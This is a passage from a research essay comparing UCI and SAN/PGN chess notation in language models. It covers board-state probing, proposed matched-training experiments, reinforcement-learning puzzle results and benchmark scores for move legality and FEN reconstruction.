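- **Layer.** Balogh and Jelasity tested only the last layer. Edits to that layer alone barely worked in the 8-layer PGN model, so the same test might have made its board look unused too.
- **Labels.** If a model represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", a probe for White and Black may find a pattern that goes along with the board but isn't what the model uses.
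- **Size of the change.** Karvonen's edits are large enough to erase a piece. Balogh and Jelasity's gradients describe the effect of a tiny change, and a model might respond only to a large one.
- **Training.** Many of the 24 UCI models learned from random games, or learned to predict all legal moves equally. The ordinary Lichess model is the most similar to Karvonen's, and its two gradients were also the least independent, though still nearly perpendicular.

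Researchers could check most of these explanations without training another language model, because both studies' models and code are public. They could try Karvonen's edits at every layer of the Lichess UCI model and run the gradient test on the last layer of the PGN models. If the UCI model responded to edits in its middle layers and the PGN models' gradients were nearly perpendicular, the disagreement would probably be due to the methods, not the notation.

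### An experiment that could settle it

No published study seems to have trained matched models from scratch on UCI and SAN. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compares the two notations, but in general-purpose models that had probably already seen much more SAN than UCI.

A better experiment would start with games stored in a form that doesn't depend on notation. Badanin's processing pipeline stores each move as a 16-bit number, for example. A program could then write the same games in four versions, with one token for each part of a move. Suppose a rook on a1 captures on d1 and gives check, and another rook could have made the same capture:

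| Version | Tokens | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| UCI | a1, d1 | – |
| Piece-annotated | R, a1, d1 | Adds the piece |
| SAN without marks | R, a, d1 | Removes the full starting square |
| Full SAN | R, a, x, d1, + | Adds the marks for captures and checks |

Comparing UCI directly with full SAN would change all of these things at once. Including the two intermediate versions would show which change matters. SAN without marks would keep the letters and numbers that show which of two pieces moved, because some moves would otherwise be ambiguous. Both SAN versions would write P for pawns, to match the piece-annotated version.

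A controlled comparison would use the same architecture for every model. Piece letters add a token to each move, so a piece-annotated model trained on the same number of games would get more tokens and more computation, while one trained on the same number of tokens would get fewer games. Researchers should run the comparison both ways, since a difference that appeared under only one budget might have little to do with the information in the notation.

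Every version should also end each move with a separator token. Without one, it isn't clear after Qe3 that the move is over, because a plus sign may follow. Balogh and Jelasity use an outside program to find the last token of each UCI move, because a promotion adds a third token. With a separator, the probes could read every version at an equivalent point. The researchers should test all layers and both kinds of labels, include untrained networks, and report exact-board accuracy and accuracy on pieces that have moved.

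To avoid the problem of parsers, they could measure how much probability the model gives to legal moves in total:

L = Σ P(text of m | game so far), summed over all legal moves m.

L would be 1 for a model that never wrote an illegal or misspelled move. Adding the probabilities of harmless misspellings, such as a missing plus sign, to L would show how much of the gap between L and 1 was due to spelling. Perplexity per move would also be comparable, because each version has only one correct way to write a given game.

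The test set would need about 110,000 moves per model, or roughly 1,600 games, to give researchers an 80% chance of telling a true legal-move rate of 99.80% from one of 99.85%. It would need more if errors cluster within games. It should also include random games cut to the lengths of human ones, as Walker and Lyons did, because ordinary games may be so easy that models score about the same under each notation.

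A useful second experiment would use Walker and Lyons' training method to compare notations instead of architectures. It would show how well a model can recover the board from each notation when it trains on the correct answers. If SAN matched UCI in this experiment but did worse in the first, the SAN text would contain enough usable information, but next-move prediction would teach the model to use it less well than it does with UCI.

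At least three training runs per setup would give some idea of how much the results vary by chance. UCI, as the reference for the other notations, would need only one budget, so each size of training set would require seven setups and 21 runs. Balogh and Jelasity trained 48 models for their paper, and the longest run with the GPT-2 design took 37 hours on a single graphics card.

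## Does notation matter for models pretrained on general text?

General-purpose language models seem to produce better chess moves in SAN than in UCI. The experiments behind this finding gave the models the current position, so they don't show that SAN makes the board easier to track. Feng and colleagues asked for the board after the same games in both notations, and their chess-trained models did better with PGN, but those models' training had also included far more PGN.

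### Practice and difficulty

Researchers can give one pretrained model the same game in two notations. This removes the differences in size, architecture and training that make models trained from scratch hard to compare.

The drawback is that the model already knows one notation better. People write about chess in algebraic notation, while UCI is mostly used to pass moves between programs. Feng and colleagues collected 73,200 blog articles, about 8,000 books and 140,000 forum posts to train ChessGPT, all written for human readers. A model trained on text like this will have seen Nf3 explained many times and g1f3 rarely.

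Suppose a model pretrained on general text reports the board correctly after 80% of games written in SAN and 60% of games written in UCI. The board may be harder to track from UCI moves, or the model may have seen less UCI in training. The model may also recall positions from well-known openings in SAN without tracking the board.

The opposite result, in which a pretrained model tracked the board better in UCI, would be easier to interpret. The model would have seen less UCI in training, so familiarity could not explain the advantage.

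### Reinforcement learning with SAN and UCI

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* reports the clearest difference between the notations. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to solve chess puzzles. For each of 19,200 positions, the model wrote eight answers. A separate chess network estimated the chance of winning after each proposed move, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The test used 10,000 other puzzles and gave credit only when the model matched every move of the solution.

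The models learned with SAN, levelling off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved in the main training runs. They did substantially worse with UCI. The researchers show this comparison as training curves and give no UCI score in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They speculate that the models had seen much more SAN before the experiment, but they didn't measure how common each notation was in the training data.

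A difference in tracking didn't cause the gap. Each prompt gave the current position in FEN and listed the legal moves, so the model only had to pick one.

A list of legal moves also contains more information in SAN than in UCI, so familiarity isn't the only possible explanation. One of the published examples has White's queen on g6 and Black's king on h8. The list includes Qg8+, Qe8, Qh7+ and Qg7#. In UCI, these would be g6g8, g6e8, g6h7 and g6g7, and nothing would mark the last one as checkmate. A smaller model from the same study, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly chose Qg7# while describing Black's king as in the centre, so it may have learned to look for the hash sign.

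The piece letters in SAN could help as well. To identify the piece that g6g7 moves, the model has to find g6 in the FEN, where the sixth rank is `bp3nQp`, and count the 3 as three empty squares to place Q on the g-file. The SAN move starts with Q, so the model can skip this step.

If the UCI prompts also listed their legal moves in UCI, the experiment changed both how familiar the notation was to the model and how much information the listed moves contained. Adding piece letters and marks for captures, checks and checkmates to the UCI list would help separate the two effects.

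### FEN or PGN as input

The same researchers also described the position to the models with a FEN line, the PGN record of the game, or both, and found similar performance each time.

This comparison is closer to a test of tracking, since a model given only PGN has to work out the board from the moves. If the models had relied heavily on the board and had trouble reconstructing it, they should have done better with FEN, but the scores were similar. Although the models may have reconstructed the board well, it seems more likely that they made little use of it in either form and relied mostly on the list of legal moves. When the researchers removed that list from the FEN prompts, the models learned nothing meaningful, even in SAN.

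A separate test supports this reading. The researchers gave six models a FEN line and one to five SAN moves, then asked for the new position in FEN. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and all six scored 0.0%. Familiarity with SAN was evidently not enough to make them good at updating a board.

The zeros may understate what the models knew, because an answer with one misplaced piece scores the same as nonsense. Some of the basic models also had trouble giving a usable answer. When another test asked for the better of two moves, the basic Llama model scored 12.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 52.4%. But that version still scored 0.0% on the board test, so answer format is unlikely to be the whole problem. There was no UCI version of the test.

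### Illegal moves when the model sees the board

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, report a similar advantage for SAN in stronger models. The paper mainly studies how to describe a chess engine's plans in words that help a player solve puzzles, using two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, as players. In an appendix, they mention that the models made fewer illegal moves with PGN-style notation than with UCI, and suggest that this is because algebraic notation is more common in training text.

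This evidence is weak because Cui and colleagues give no error rates or number of moves tested, and they don't specify whether both models showed the effect. Their prompts also supply the current board in FEN, so the remark again concerns writing moves rather than tracking the board.

Unlike in the reinforcement learning result, the prompts here contain no list of legal moves, so the model can't benefit from reading check and checkmate signs in one. But UCI still requires the model to write the piece's starting square as well as its destination, and SAN can hide a mistake about which knight is moving. SAN could therefore produce fewer illegal moves even in a model equally familiar with both notations.

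Another benchmark suggests that stronger models can write UCI fairly well. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moved at random. All moves were in UCI, and a model could request the board and the legal moves before choosing. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 30 of its games.

The researchers also tested two models without the list of legal moves, giving them the board in FEN. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

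| Setting | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Board as chess symbols, legal moves available | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board as plain letters, legal moves available | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board in FEN, legal moves available | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in FEN, no legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Without the list, o4-mini still scored 86.7%, so it could usually produce legal UCI moves from a FEN line, though not necessarily on the first attempt, since the benchmark allows retries after an illegal move. Grok 3 Mini depended much more on the list.

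In the first three rows, changing only how the board was drawn raised o4-mini's score by almost 22 points but barely affected Grok 3 Mini. A difference between SAN and UCI prompts in one model could be just as specific to that model. Kolasani and colleagues didn't test SAN, so their results can't show whether either model would have done better with it.

### Asking for the whole board

A more direct test is to give a model only the moves and ask for the resulting position. Feng and colleagues did this in 2023 with the games from the BIG-bench test, first in UCI and then converted to PGN. The model had to answer in FEN, and its score was the similarity between its answer and the correct FEN string. They based this similarity on the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

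ChessGPT-Chat is ChessGPT-Base after additional training on conversations.

| Model | Games | UCI to FEN | PGN to FEN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessGPT-Base | Short | 95.1 | 96.7 | +1.6 |
| | Medium | 89.9 | 94.8 | +4.9 |
| | Long | 85.7 | 95.4 | +9.7 |
| ChessGPT-Chat | Short | 95.7 | 95.8 | +0.1 |
| | Medium | 88.6 | 93.6 | +5.0 |
| | Long | 81.4 | 82.7 | +1.3 |

PGN did better than UCI in all six comparisons, although two of the differences are within the margin of error. For ChessGPT-Base, the gap grew with the length of the game, as one would expect if UCI requires a model to trace pieces back through more and more moves. But for ChessGPT-Chat, the gap nearly disappeared on long games, which is evidence against a fixed disadvantage from reading UCI.

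The training data again favours PGN, because ChessGPT had read many more games in PGN than in UCI. Its training included about 21 million game records from Lichess, professional players and chess engines, and such records are normally stored in PGN. Its chess exercises included converting both notations to FEN, so it had also practised the exact task in UCI.

PGN also makes the two counters at the end of a FEN line easier to fill in because it numbers the moves and marks captures. If the scoring included these counters, getting both wrong late in a game could make three or four of about 60 characters wrong and lower the score by five to seven points. That could account for much of the 9.7-point gap even if the model tracked the pieces equally well with either notation.

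The similarity scores also overstate how well the models track the board. In the seven-move example used throughout the 2021 experiments, a model that gave the position before the last move would score about 90%, and one that gave the starting position would score at least 60%. A model that scores 85.7% may therefore still make serious errors, and the score can't be converted into exact-board accuracy.

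By the same calculation, the two models without chess training, LLaMA-7B and RedPajama-Base, probably weren't answering in FEN. They scored between 1.8% and 8.9%, lower than almost any well-formed FEN line would have. Feng and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the models couldn't track the whole board, but if the answers weren't in FEN, we can learn little from the scores about tracking in either notation.

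Later tests by Harang and colleagues instead score answers by comparing the legal continuations from the model's position with those from the true one, m moves ahead. In the seven-move example, writing N instead of B for the bishop on b5 and getting the move number wrong are both one-character errors. Only the first changes which moves are legal, so their measures penalize it more.

Walker and Lyons found that GPT-4o reconstructed positions less reliably as the move sequences grew longer, but they didn't compare SAN with UCI. They also note that their method is sensitive to how the prompt is written, which would complicate extending it to both notations. Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025), which they cite as related work, also tests pretrained models on producing a final position. As its name suggests, it converts from PGN, so it doesn't compare the two notations either.

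### Separating familiarity from tracking

None of these experiments tested models released in 2026. The low scores of Qwen2.5 and Llama3.1 do not reliably indicate how well current models perform, and the gap between notations may also have changed. A model that reasons in text before answering can write out the board after each move or translate UCI into SAN while reasoning. Either would make the original notation less important but the answer longer.

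A better test would vary only the notation of the game history. Researchers could ask the same question each time, such as which piece stands on c4, and accept the answer in ordinary words, so the model wouldn't have to write legal moves or format FEN. They should also use several phrasings of the prompt, and games made of random legal moves so that the model can't rely on remembered openings.

Researchers could measure the effect of familiarity by adding a disguised version of SAN that uses different letters for the pieces, with the code explained in the prompt. This version contains the same information as SAN, but the model has not been trained on it. If accuracy fell sharply, familiarity would be a plausible explanation for much of SAN's advantage over UCI. The drop would be an upper estimate of familiarity's effect, because the model would also have to recall the code.

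Testing piece-annotated notation could help show whether a model does poorly with UCI because the notation is unfamiliar or because it omits the piece type. Like UCI moves, piece-annotated moves such as Ng1f3 are probably much rarer than SAN in ordinary text, but they give both the piece and its starting square. If a model did poorly with UCI but well with piece-annotated moves, the missing piece type would be a better explanation. If it did poorly with both, unfamiliarity would be more likely, and further training on equal amounts of each notation would show whether the gap with SAN closes.
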